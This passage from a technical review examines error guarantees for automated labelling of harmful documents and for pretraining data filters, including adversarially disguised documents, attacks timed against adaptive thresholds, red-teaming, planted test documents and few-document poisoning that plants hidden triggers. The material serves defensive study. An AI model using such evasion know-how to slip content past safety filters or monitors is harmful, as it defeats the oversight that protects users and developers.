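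Clustering gave mixed results. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person who compared the two would probably notice the difference. On MURA, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. One likely obstacle, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that networks learn during training to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the task, so their features may not contain the detail that causes the errors. Sorting the data by recorded attributes fails when nobody recorded the relevant one, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the important failures in medical imaging often do not match the available records.

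All these methods need known mistakes. In the running example, a random check of 5,000 auto-labels contains an average of 0.5 disguised documents, which is too few to form a cluster. Finding even one would be useful, though, because the team could search the pool for similar documents. The search might find most of the others, but the team would not know how many remained.

Once a team knows which group contains the mistakes, correcting the confidence scores within it can help a lot. Suppose all 100 disguised documents come from one forum with 10,000 auto-labelled documents. The error rate there is 1%, and the multicalibration algorithm that Candès and colleagues use would lower the scores of the whole forum if the team set the algorithm's tolerance below one percentage point. The forum's documents would then rank below the other 980,000 auto-labelled ones. People could read the forum's documents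 in about 170 hours and find all 100 disguised ones. About 300 random checks within the forum would have a 95% chance of finding at least one disguised document. It would take almost 30,000 random checks across all the auto-labels to have the same chance.

Applying one correction to a whole group cannot separate the right labels from the wrong ones within it. Surana gave each group its own threshold for calling a comment toxic, to reduce the gap in error. The gap for comments that mention white people shrank only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments that mention Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Most harmless comments already had low toxicity scores, but a few scored as high as toxic comments, so no threshold could separate those few from the toxic ones.

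### Estimating misses from two detectors

Two detectors can give an estimate of how many harmful documents both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from the study of populations that nobody can count in full. Suppose people confirm 800 harmful documents found by one detector and 720 found by another, with 640 in common. The second detector found 640 of the first detector's 800, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all harmful documents, its 720 finds imply a total of

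800 × 720 / 640 = 900

The detectors found 880 different documents between them, so the estimate suggests that both missed another 20. In the running example, the true total is 1,000. Neither detector can find the 100 disguised documents, so these add nothing to any of the three counts. The estimate covers only the 900 harmful documents that at least one detector could have found.

The usual confidence interval reflects only chance variation, not the possibility that both detectors tend to miss the same documents. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, known as Chapman's, to estimate how many of 2,000 prediction markets belonged to a category. A keyword search flagged 49, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were in both, which gave an estimate of 91 with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. Applied to the 800, 720 and 640 documents, the same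 formulas give an interval of about 890 to 910, which is narrow because the counts are large.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent. If they tend to find the same documents, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* therefore treats its result as a diagnostic rather than a count. With more detectors, a weaker assumption is enough. According to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), standard models for several lists (here, the documents each detector finds) allow some dependence between the lists but still assume that no interaction involves all of them at once. Disguised documents that every detector misses can violate this assumption, and the counts would not show the violation.

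*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for panels of language models, because the models share training data and methods. Without that assumption, the models' answers alone support only a range for the true share of a category.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the true total is probably above 900, and the team has reason to think that at least 20 harmful documents remain. So a large estimate of missed documents is good evidence that labelling is incomplete, though a small one is only weak evidence that it is complete. To find out whether both detectors miss the same kinds of documents, the team still needs experts who can recognise the disguised documents to check a random sample of the documents that neither detector flagged.

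## Disguised examples and data that change

An error guarantee still holds when a disguised document fools only the model, as long as the document was in the pool before the team drew the validation sample. The guarantee can break if the document also fools the experts, because the reference labels are then wrong, or if it arrives after the sample is drawn, because the sample could not have included it.

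### Disguises that deceive only the model

The guarantee that Candès and colleagues prove for PAC labeling holds for any fixed pool, so it needs no assumption about who wrote the documents or why. Even if an attacker wrote every document in the pool and knew the model's score for each, the probability that the dataset error exceeds the tolerance would still be at most the stated failure probability. This holds only if the attacker doesn't know or influence which documents the team will sample. The team also has to keep copies of the documents, because a web page can change after an expert has checked it.

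Suppose an attacker puts 20,000 disguised documents in a pool of a million, and the model mislabels them with more confidence than it has in any other label. The tolerance is 1%, or 10,000 wrong labels, and experts check 1,000 random documents, about 20 of them disguised. The exact bound on the error passes 1% at the fifth mistake, so PAC labeling accepts only about 5,000 of the model's labels, and people label the other 995,000 documents. Selective labelling then saves almost no work, but the dataset error stays within the tolerance.

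An attacker who wants harmful documents to pass as harmless is more likely to succeed with fewer of them. If the pool contains 2,500 disguised documents, a validation sample of 1,000 has an 89% chance of including four or fewer, in which case the method accepts all the confident labels. All the disguised documents outside the sample then stay in the dataset as "harmless", although the dataset error is only about 0.25%. Because that error is within the tolerance, a larger validation sample would make this outcome more likely.

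A limit on the miss rate is harder to evade in this way. With the 900 ordinary harmful documents from the running example, the pool would contain 3,400 harmful documents, and 74% of them would be disguised. A random sample of 29 harmful documents would include about 21 disguised ones. Each disguised document the attacker adds also makes harmful documents easier to find by random sampling.

### Disguises that also deceive the experts

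If the experts make the same mistakes as the model, the team needs evidence that the disguise does not affect. The main tests in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* used such evidence. The model classified cells from images of stained tissue, but the reference labels came from measuring which genes were active in each cell, so a misleading appearance could not affect both. For a document, the team could investigate who published it and what else that source has published. This takes far longer than a minute per document, so the team may have time to check only a small random sample.

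### Documents that arrive after the check

An attacker can also wait until the team has set its threshold. Many statistical guarantees then fail because they depend on exchangeability. Documents are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are documents taken from a fixed pool in random order.

If 99 checked harmful documents and one new one are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks by confidence score, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten that look most harmless. But an attacker who can test documents against the labeller can send only the one that looks most harmless, so the new document may rank as the most harmless-looking every time.

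The effect of such a change differs between guarantees.

| Guarantee | What must not change | What happens if it does |
|---|---|---|
| PAC labeling | The pool, once the team has drawn the sample | Later documents have no guarantee |
| SGR and threshold-based auto-labeling | The distribution of documents | The bound describes the old documents, and the error on new ones can be much higher |
| Conformal Labeling | The distribution of documents | The p-values of wrong labels and the estimated number of mistakes can both be too low |
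| Neyman-Pearson and class-conditional methods | The distribution within each class | A change in prevalence does no harm, but a new disguise can raise the miss rate |

A small number of new documents can greatly raise one error rate while barely affecting another. Suppose the team applies its old threshold to a second million documents with the same mix as the first, and an attacker adds 500 disguised harmful documents. The dataset error rises from 0.01% to 0.06%, still far below a tolerance of 1%. The miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, because 600 of the 1,500 harmful documents are disguised. If a share *δ* of the documents used to calculate an error rate comes from a new source, the rate can rise by up to *δ*. Here *δ* is 0.05% for the dataset error, which covers the whole pool, and one third for the miss rate, which covers only the harmful documents.

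### A test with altered photographs

Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on photographs that differed from the validation sample. The sample came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the test images came from a version with artificially altered brightness at five levels of severity.

| Test images | Model accuracy | Error at a 5% target | Error at a 10% target | Correct labels accepted at a 10% target |
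|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.29% | 5.00% | 9.85% | 79.62% |
| Mildest change | 68.98% | 5.88% | 11.74% | 81.36% |
| Middle level | 64.15% | 5.94% | 11.70% | 78.05% |
| Strongest change | 52.75% | 5.56% | 11.75% | 72.09% |

The error exceeded the target at every level, but by less than two percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust in practice to moderate shifts, although they have no theoretical guarantee for such cases. They also argue that these shifts should rarely arise, because a team normally draws the validation sample from the pool it will label. This is true for a fixed pool but not for documents that arrive later.

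The error seems to have risen so little because the change in brightness made the model less confident as well as less accurate. At the strongest level, the model was wrong on 47% of the images, compared with about 27% predicted from the validation sample. If these mistakes had passed the confidence threshold as often as mistakes on ordinary photographs, the error at a 10% target would have been almost 18%. It was 11.75%, which implies that they passed only about two thirds as often.

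An attacker, by contrast, aims for a wrong label with a high score. If all the mistakes at the strongest level had scored higher than every mistake in the validation sample, their p-values would have been close to zero. The method would have accepted essentially all of them, and its error would have been at least 47%. The brightness test therefore gives little evidence about attacks, even weak ones.

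### Reweighting the checked examples

If the team knows how the data has changed, it can sometimes correct for the change. The usual case is covariate shift, in which the mix of documents changes but the correct label for each kind does not. The team gives each checked document the weight

*w*(*x*) = how common documents like *x* are now / how common they were in the old pool

Suppose forum posts made up 5% of the old pool and make up 20% of the new one. Each checked forum post then gets a weight of 4, and every other checked document gets a weight of 0.84. Huang and colleagues mention that Jin and Candès adapted related selection methods to covariate shift and suggest that Conformal Labeling could use the same idea.

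Reweighting makes the sample less informative, because a few documents dominate the result. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is a standard measure of this loss. In the forum example, 1,000 checked documents have an effective sample size of about 680. If forum posts had made up only 0.1% of the old pool, the sample would typically contain one forum post, with a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would be about 25. If the old pool had contained no forum posts, no weight could make up for their absence.

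A new disguise usually violates the assumptions of reweighting, no matter how the team describes the documents. If *x* is the full text, the correct label for each text stays the same, but the checked sample contains no texts with the new disguise to reweight. If *x* is coarser, such as the topic or the confidence score, the sample may contain documents with the same *x*, but these are now harmful more often than before, so the old labels understate how often they are harmful.

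### CARED: random review of every batch

CARED, the method in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, keeps checking random examples as data arrives. It builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 and which adjusts a threshold after each prediction. The older method needs to see the correct label every time. CARED needs it only for a random share of each batch. For harmful and harmless documents, it would work as follows:

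1. A batch arrives, and the model gives each document a score for each of the two labels.
2. The method gives each document a set of plausible labels. It includes "harmful" if the document's score for that label reaches a cut-off, and treats "harmless" in the same way.
3. If the set contains one label, the document receives it. If the set is empty, the document receives the label with the highest score. If both labels remain, the document goes to a person.
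4. Experts review a random share of the batch, such as 10%, chosen after the sets are final.
5. The method adjusts the cut-offs for the next batch.

The cut-off for "harmful" is the score below which a share *a* of recently reviewed harmful documents fall. After each batch, the method changes *a* by the rule

new *a* = old *a* + *γ* × (*α* × *n* − *m*)

Here *n* is the number of harmful documents among those reviewed, *m* is the number of these whose sets left out "harmful", *α* is the error limit, and *γ* is the step size. With a limit of 10%, one omission lowers *a* as much as nine correct inclusions raise it. A lower *a* makes the method treat more documents as possibly harmful.

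The rule works without any assumption about the data because *a* can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. When *a* is below 0, every set includes "harmful", so there are no omissions and *a* can only rise. When *a* is above 1, every set omits "harmful", so *a* can only fall. Adding up the changes in *a* shows that the share of omissions among reviewed harmful documents must approach *α*. Because the reviewed documents are a random part of each batch, the same holds for the unreviewed ones. A wrong auto-label requires an omission, so the share of unreviewed harmful documents that are wrongly auto-labelled is at most *α* in the long run.

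This limits the miss rate even if attackers keep changing their disguises, as long as the experts are right and harmful documents keep arriving. The limit applies to all unreviewed documents of a class, including those the machine does not label. The researchers leave a guarantee for the auto-labels alone, and one for streams of limited length, to future work.

The tests of CARED used 315,404 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, with a 10% limit and 10% review. Each batch was a region of about 500 cells. The regions arrived in random order, in the order a pathologist might scan them, or in an order that favoured the cell type whose measured error was furthest from the target. In most cases, the share of omissions within each cell type approached 10%. The largest gaps were for rare types, such as one that made up 4.7% of the lung cells. Up to 70% of all lung cells needed no expert,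 but almost no hormone-producing cells in the pancreas received auto-labels, because the model was unreliable on them.

Setting the cut-offs only once, from ten randomly chosen regions, worked less well than CARED. In 200 trials on the pancreas data, the final errors varied widely around 10%, whereas CARED's stayed close to it. Choosing regions at random makes the regions exchangeable but not the cells, because cells in one region resemble each other. A team that sampled whole websites instead of single documents would have the same problem.

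The researchers also used an annotator's labels for colon tissue cells, in the order the annotator chose them. The error stayed near the target even with only 1,374 cells in 37 rounds and about four reviewed per round. However, the researchers had combined several rare cell types into one class to avoid very scarce classes.

A harmful category with a prevalence of 0.1% is about 20 times rarer than the rarest type in the pancreas data. If the million documents in the running example arrived in batches of 1,000, each batch would contain one harmful document on average. Experts would read 100,000 documents and find about 100 harmful ones, so the cut-off for "harmful" would change only about once every ten batches.

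CARED also has no safety margin. Under ideal conditions, it would settle near the threshold that misses 10% of harmful documents in the running example, whereas the order-statistic rule would choose a much stricter threshold to guarantee the 10% limit.

### Selective auditing: learning from spot checks

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* describes a method that limits the share of a model's mistakes that nobody reviews. Whenever the model proposes a label, the method either accepts it or sends it to an expert, who corrects any mistake. The quantity it limits is

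expected number of unaudited mistakes / expected number of mistakes

In the running example, suppose the model would label every document harmless if nobody intervened. Its mistakes would then be the 1,000 harmful documents, and the quantity would equal the miss rate. If the model also raised false alarms, the team would have to count only misses as mistakes. Otherwise, the method could correct 9,000 false alarms, leave all 1,000 misses unaudited, and still meet a 10% limit.

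The simplest version has a threshold *τ* on the confidence score. An expert checks every label with a score below *τ* and spot-checks each of the others with a small probability *γ*. With a limit *α* and a step size *η*, the threshold changes only when an expert finds a mistake:

- If a spot check finds it, *τ* rises by *η* × (1 − *γ* − *α*) / *γ*.
- If its score was below the threshold, *τ* falls by *η* × *α*.

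With *α* = 10%, *γ* = 1% and *η* = 0.01, a mistake found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.89, almost the whole range of scores, because it stands for about 100 mistakes above the threshold. A mistake found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

As in CARED, the threshold cannot drift far, and this leads to the guarantee

|share of mistakes unaudited − *α*| ≤ (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*

where *n* is the expected number of mistakes. The guarantee needs no assumption about the data or the scores, but it is weak when mistakes are rare. The table shows how far the miss rate in the running example could exceed a 10% limit, with *n* = 1,000. The number of spot checks assumes that 990,000 documents stay above the threshold.

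| Spot-check probability and step size | Spot checks | Possible excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.01 | 9,900 | 20 percentage points |
| 5% and 0.05 | 49,500 | 4 percentage points |
| 10% and 0.1 | 99,000 | 2 percentage points |

If experts work through batches instead of single documents, 1/*γ* in the formula is multiplied by the size of the largest batch. With batches of 1,000, the bound for this example would be far above 100%.

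The paper proposes two other quantities to limit. The first is the number of unaudited mistakes divided by the number of all decisions. The bound on this quantity is tight even when mistakes are rare, but the quantity is the same as the dataset error, so limiting it does little to protect a rare category. The second is the share of mistakes left unaudited, averaged over possible runs. This guarantee assumes that an audit never leads to more mistakes later, which would be false if an attacker responded to each discovery by sending more disguised documents.

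A more complex version of the method saves as much expert work as possible. If the data could change in any way, the best share of documents that any such method can promise to leave unaudited is

*α* + (1 − *α*) × (share of documents that score above the model's most confident mistake)

The disguised documents in the running example are spread evenly among the confident labels, so only about 1% of documents score above all of them. The method could then guarantee leaving only about 11% of documents unaudited. If the documents were independent draws from one distribution, it could in principle leave 99% unaudited, as in the running example. Guarding against a possible attack therefore requires far more auditing, even if nobody attacks.

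The researchers tested three versions on data-labelling tasks. GPT-4o labelled the political bias of articles and opinions on climate change, and an image classifier labelled two sets of photographs. The share of mistakes left unaudited was generally close to the limit. The most efficient version saved the most expert work, often nearly as much as the best fixed threshold chosen with all the answers known, but on ImageNet it left somewhat more mistakes unaudited than the other versions. The simple rule saved the least work, and adjusting the confidence scores as audit results came in improved this rule.

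Two further tests concerned unsafe chatbot responses. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the confidence score was the share of votes that rated it safe. Two of the three versions slightly exceeded the limit on one dataset, which contained disguised requests designed to defeat automated judges. But unsafe responses in that dataset had an average score of only 0.05, compared with 0.74 for safe ones. GPT-5.4 therefore recognised most of the unsafe responses, and the test included few of the confident mistakes that matter in the running example.

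Unsafe responses were also common in these two datasets, at 30% and 21%. As the researchers made mistakes rarer in another task, the most efficient version exceeded its limit by more. They had capped one of its internal variables to save expert work. The theory covers only the uncapped version, which kept to the limit better.

### A short burst of harmful documents

A limit on the long-run average miss rate allows many misses in a short time. Suppose all 100 disguised documents arrive in one batch. CARED assigns its labels before experts review 10% of the batch, so about 90 of them end up labelled "harmless". The cut-off changes only for the next batch. If CARED catches all the other harmful documents, the miss rate over the whole stream is about 9%, within the 10% limit.

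Selective auditing can react within the burst if experts check documents one at a time. If the first discovery raises the threshold above the remaining disguised documents, about 63 of the 100 pass on average when the spot-check probability is 1%, and about nine when it is 10%. At 1%, there is a 37% chance that spot checks miss all 100.

Past successes make both methods less strict. In selective auditing, each mistake that experts find below the threshold lowers it slightly. With the settings above, 500 obviously harmful documents could lower the threshold by 0.5, half the range of scores, just before a burst. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum threshold, but more documents will then go to experts.

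*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* also bounds how far the error in individual batches can stray from the target. The bound depends mainly on how much each batch differs from the recently reviewed examples, and a new disguise increases that difference. Another term in the bound depends on the number of examples of the class in each batch. With one harmful document per batch and 10% review, this term alone is above 100%, so the bound gives no protection.

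People can respond faster than the update rules. In the burst above, experts would find about ten disguised documents in one review, whereas they normally find a harmful document only once in ten batches. The team could then stop and reread the whole batch, if it had not yet used the labels. Neither method revisits old labels by itself.

The team could also collect documents into closed pools and draw a new random sample from each. This restores the guarantee for a fixed pool, but experts have to read many more documents when the category is rare. If the million documents came in ten pools of 100,000, each pool would contain about 100 harmful documents. To show that the miss rate was below 10% in each pool, experts would have to read about a quarter of it. That adds up to 250,000 documents, compared with 29,000 for one large pool.

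### Searching for failures and planting test examples

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can find disguises that a random check would miss. In an early study, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They hired people to find harmful passages that the classifier accepted, and added these to its training data. This raised the average time people needed to find another failure from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that helped them search. Performance on ordinary test data did not change, so testing on that data alone would not have shown the improvement.

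A random test would thus have shown no difference between the two classifiers, although people took twice as long to fool one as the other. The time needed to find a failure depends on the searchers' skill and tools, so it does not measure the miss rate. People still found failures in the improved classifier within an hour, and attackers with better tools or more time might find others.

The team can measure a miss rate by planting examples. It mixes harmful documents with known disguises into the pool, hides their origin from the model and the experts, and counts how many end up labelled harmless. If the process catches all of 299 randomly chosen planted documents, the miss rate for documents from the same source is below 1% with 95% confidence. Producing these documents may take far less work than finding the same number of harmful ones by random sampling.

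The result does not apply to disguises the team has not thought of. Suppose 60 of the 100 disguised documents in the running example use a disguise the team knows, and 40 use one it doesn't. After the team improves its labeller, the process catches all 299 planted documents and all 60 that use the known disguise. The other 40 still pass, so the true miss rate is 4%. A planted document that passes clearly shows a weakness, but catching every planted document does not put an upper limit on the miss rate for the whole category.

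Planted documents can also test the experts and the update rules. If an expert labels a planted document harmless, some reference labels are probably wrong, and comparing the expert with the model might never reveal this. A team that uses CARED or selective auditing could plant 100 documents in one batch and count how many pass before the threshold changes. After the test, the team would have to remove the planted documents from the finished dataset, and also from the update rule's counts so that they don't affect the threshold for real documents.

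## Filters for harmful training data and the effect of what they miss

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, from hundreds of billions of words of largely unreviewed text. Several research teams have published filters that find harmful documents in this text. The four described below label documents with keyword lists and classifiers, and no person reviews the doubtful ones. The teams estimated the filters' error mostly by comparing one model's labels with another's. The effect of a missed document depends on what a model can learn from it.

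### A keyword list that passes nine documents in ten

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. As a safer substitute for the real thing, they filtered out text on "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their pretraining data contained about 410 million web documents, and the filter worked in three steps:

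1. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that contained the unwanted knowledge, and then checked whether each term was relevant. The final list had 6,178 terms.
2. The filter kept every document with fewer than two of these terms. This was 91.58% of the pretraining documents, and nothing checked them further.
3. A small classifier, ModernBERT, read the remaining documents. The filter removed a document if any part of it scored above a threshold.

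The keyword list therefore works like an automatic labeller with 91.58% coverage, but it escalates documents to a classifier instead of to people. The team set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 without deriving it from an error limit. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, where the data is more scientific. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

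O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on labelled documents. Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain the unwanted knowledge, and recall is 100% minus the miss rate.

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same documents plus web documents | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The paper gives no such figures for the ModernBERT classifier.

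The 98% recall, or about one harmful document missed in 50, applies only to scientific papers and to the lectures, articles and exams that a language model had made from them. The list could not miss any of the web documents in the test because it had already escalated all of them. Consistent with this, the published figures imply about 194 misses among the 9,782 harmful papers and rewrites, and still about 194 after the team added 1,027 harmful web documents. The test therefore did not measure recall on ordinary web pages, which make up the pretraining data. A page that explains a laboratory technique in everyday words could easily contain fewer than two of the listed terms.

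The precision figures do not apply to web data either, because more than a third of the test documents were harmful. In the pretraining data, the list flagged 8.42% of documents, while ModernBERT with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 0.94%. If the classifier labelled those correctly, about one in nine of the documents flagged by the list was harmful.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They did read a few of the removed documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. These were false alarms, but reading removed documents cannot reveal the harmful ones that the filters missed. The paper states no formal guarantee.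 If only one in 100,000 of the 375 million documents that were never escalated was harmful, the filter still missed about 3,750.

The large AI companies had published even less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged whether the filter worked.

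### What the filtered models knew

The team measured what the trained models knew instead of counting missed documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and gave them two versions of a biology test. One was multiple choice and left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never saw the options together, and the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on both. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

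| Filter in main stage | Filter in last stage | Multiple choice | Options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| List only | List only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| List only | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

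The "list only" filter removed every document that contained two or more listed terms. Adding the classifier returned some of those documents to the training data, but the models' knowledge of the unwanted biology barely changed. The returned documents may have been harmless, or they may have contained too little harmful material to matter, and the test cannot show which. The test is also too short to rank the filters, because with 868 multiple-choice questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

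O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-chance scores that their filters had high enough recall. The scores are good evidence that the models learned few of the tested facts from the remaining documents, but weaker evidence about any single topic. If the filter missed every document about one technique, and only two or three questions concerned that technique, the average score would hardly change. An average error rate can hide a systematic mistake in the same way.

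### The higher of two risk scores

A keyword list can miss a harmful document that uses none of the listed words. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers that judge the text as a whole. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, first rated a subset of web documents for risk from 0 to 5. One classifier was a language model with 7 billion parameters that followed the same rating instructions, and the other was a much smaller model trained on the rated examples. The team gave each document the higher of the two classifiers' scores to catch as many unsafe documents as possible.

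Under this rule, a harmful document escapes only if both classifiers underrate it. If each misses 20% of the harmful documents and their errors are independent, 4% would escape. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured among nine language models, about 10% would. The correlation here could well be high, because one classifier followed GPT-4o-mini's instructions and the other learned from its ratings. Maini and colleagues also used some of those ratings as the correct answers when they compared classifiers, so the comparison could not reveal a kind of harm that GPT-4o-mini missed. Taking the higher score reduces misses but does not by itself put an upper limit on them.

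Flagging a document when either classifier flags it can also increase false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents, the two together wrongly flag between 5% and 10%. Maini and colleagues could accept false alarms more easily than a team that deletes whatever it flags, because they used a language model to turn much of the unsafe text into new training material. The model rewrote the text to explain the risks, or converted it into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A false alarm might therefore only produce an unnecessary rewrite, while a missed document stays in the data unchanged.

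Attempts to make the final model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, produce harmful content succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures. The improvement is the combined effect of the scoring, the rewriting, the refusals and a special tag on unsafe text, so it does not show how much harm the missed documents did.

### An audit of 975 flagged documents

Maini and colleagues released a small classifier of this kind, and Minder and colleagues used it on its own to score the documents for their language models. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rescore samples of documents the classifier had flagged with a score of 3 or more.

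Of 975 documents with the highest score, 5 ("severe"), Claude also gave a 5 to only 2.7% (about 26). It rated 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical false alarms were website registration records, piracy keyword lists, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

The figure of 2.7% is a lower bound on the share of documents in this sample that are harmful by Claude's ratings. Claude gave the remaining 36% a score from 2 to 4, and the team counted documents as harmful from a score of 3, so the share could be as high as 39%. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, so about 15% of them still counted as harmful. These figures measure agreement between two models. If Claude is too lenient, the classifier is more precise than they suggest, and only human labels could show whether this is the case.

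Low precision did little damage to the models trained on moral reflections. The team also added reflections to an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so a false alarm only added a reflection to one more harmless document. Low precision did more damage to the comparison model that learned nothing from the flagged documents, because it lost 5.5% of its training text, most of which Claude rated harmless.

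### Why the audit cannot give the miss rate

An audit of flagged documents shows how many of them are harmful but, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved, it puts no useful limit on the number of harmful documents among the rest. In the figures published by Minder and colleagues, the classifier gave 1.0% of documents a score of 5, and Claude confirmed 2.7% of those as severe, which is about 270 per million documents overall. Another 3.7% of documents had a score of 3 or 4. Claude raised 0.3% of a sample of these to severe, which adds about 110 per million. The classifier therefore flagged about 380 severe documents per million and left 953,000 documents per million unflagged. The next table shows how the miss rate for severe documents depends on how many of the unflagged documents are severe.

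| Severe documents among the unflagged | Missed per million documents | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 953 | 71% |

The audit would have had the same result in every row. Extrapolating from the scores doesn't rule out a high miss rate either. Severe documents were nine times rarer among the 3s and 4s than among the 5s. If they were ten times rarer again among the lower scores, at 0.03%, the miss rate would still be 43%, because the unflagged documents are so numerous that they would contain about 286 severe ones per million.

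Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their audit found low precision but did not measure how many harmful documents fell below the threshold. To put an upper limit on that number, they would have needed to check a random sample of unflagged documents. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 of them and finding none harmful.

### Errors in the labels of single words

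A document correctly labelled harmless can still contain a few harmful sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained short French passages, and people could later get the model to produce basic French.

The study therefore filters tokens (words or parts of words), using medical knowledge as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. A small classifier labels each token as medical or not. Its labels matched the reference labels 89% of the time, but the reference labels were noisy and came from the internal features of another language model.

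The researchers measured a filter's effect by calculating how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered data needs to match the performance of one trained on filtered data on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the factor was more than 7,000 when they removed medical tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents. Both filters brought the models' scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance.

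The researchers also made the labels worse on purpose. They flipped each label with probability *r*, so a classifier with accuracy *a* had an error rate of

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 89% and *r* = 10%, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. Models with up to 521 million parameters were then trained on the resulting data. By this measure, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, and further errors made less difference once it was high. A filter whose factor falls from 1,000 to 100 has lost most of its effect on computation, but a model trained on the filtered data may still know too little medicine to pass an exam.

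A lower classification threshold can make up for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of other text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, this brought larger models closer to the goal of performing poorly on medicine and well in general. But more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything.

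Random label flips let through a little text on every medical topic. The experiments do not test a systematic mistake, which would let through all the text on one topic. The study's argument relies on measured effects rather than a guaranteed error limit.

### When harm grows with the amount of material

A few misses may be tolerable if a model needs many documents to learn something harmful. The best evidence for this in *Deep Ignorance* is an attack that further trained the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the unwanted biology, with two passes through the papers. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. If thousands of specialised papers restore the knowledge only slowly, a few hundred stray documents among 400 million probably teach the model little.

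The comparison is inexact because a document may have a different effect early in training than in a separate stage at the end, and because the tests covered factual questions, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works well for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A missed document from that part could therefore have a larger effect than expected from its share of the data.

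A miss rate that is safe for a model with 2 billion parameters may be unsafe for one a hundred times larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models trained on filtered data needed less additional medical text, relative to their pretraining compute, to match the performance of an unfiltered model. The researchers warn that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses.

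For other kinds of harm, the miss rate may hardly matter because filtering is the wrong remedy. A model needs no rare facts to write insults or comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model from Maini and colleagues that was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Harmful retraining was only slightly less effective on this model than on an unfiltered one, and the filtered model was much easier to mislead with a series of bad examples in the prompt. Both models were small, but the result suggests that even a perfect filter would not have prevented this behaviour.

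A model can also get harmful information after training. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered biology models could use it. If a model can search the web, reducing the number of missed documents from 100 to 10 therefore protects against less than it seems to.

### When a few documents are enough

The percentage of harmful documents that a filter misses can be misleading if a small number of them is enough to do damage. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden trigger in a language model stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew. If that number is fixed, a developer who doubles the training data and keeps the same miss rate doubles the number of missed documents, which could make a safe dataset unsafe.

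Complete instructions for something dangerous could have the same effect, if a model can learn them from one document or from several copies of it. Copies are common in pretraining data. Minder and colleagues used text in which good-quality documents appeared two to seven times. Their classifier scored each document once, and they copied the score to all its duplicates. One wrong label could therefore leave up to seven copies of the same harmful text in the training data.

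### Setting the tolerance as a rate or a count

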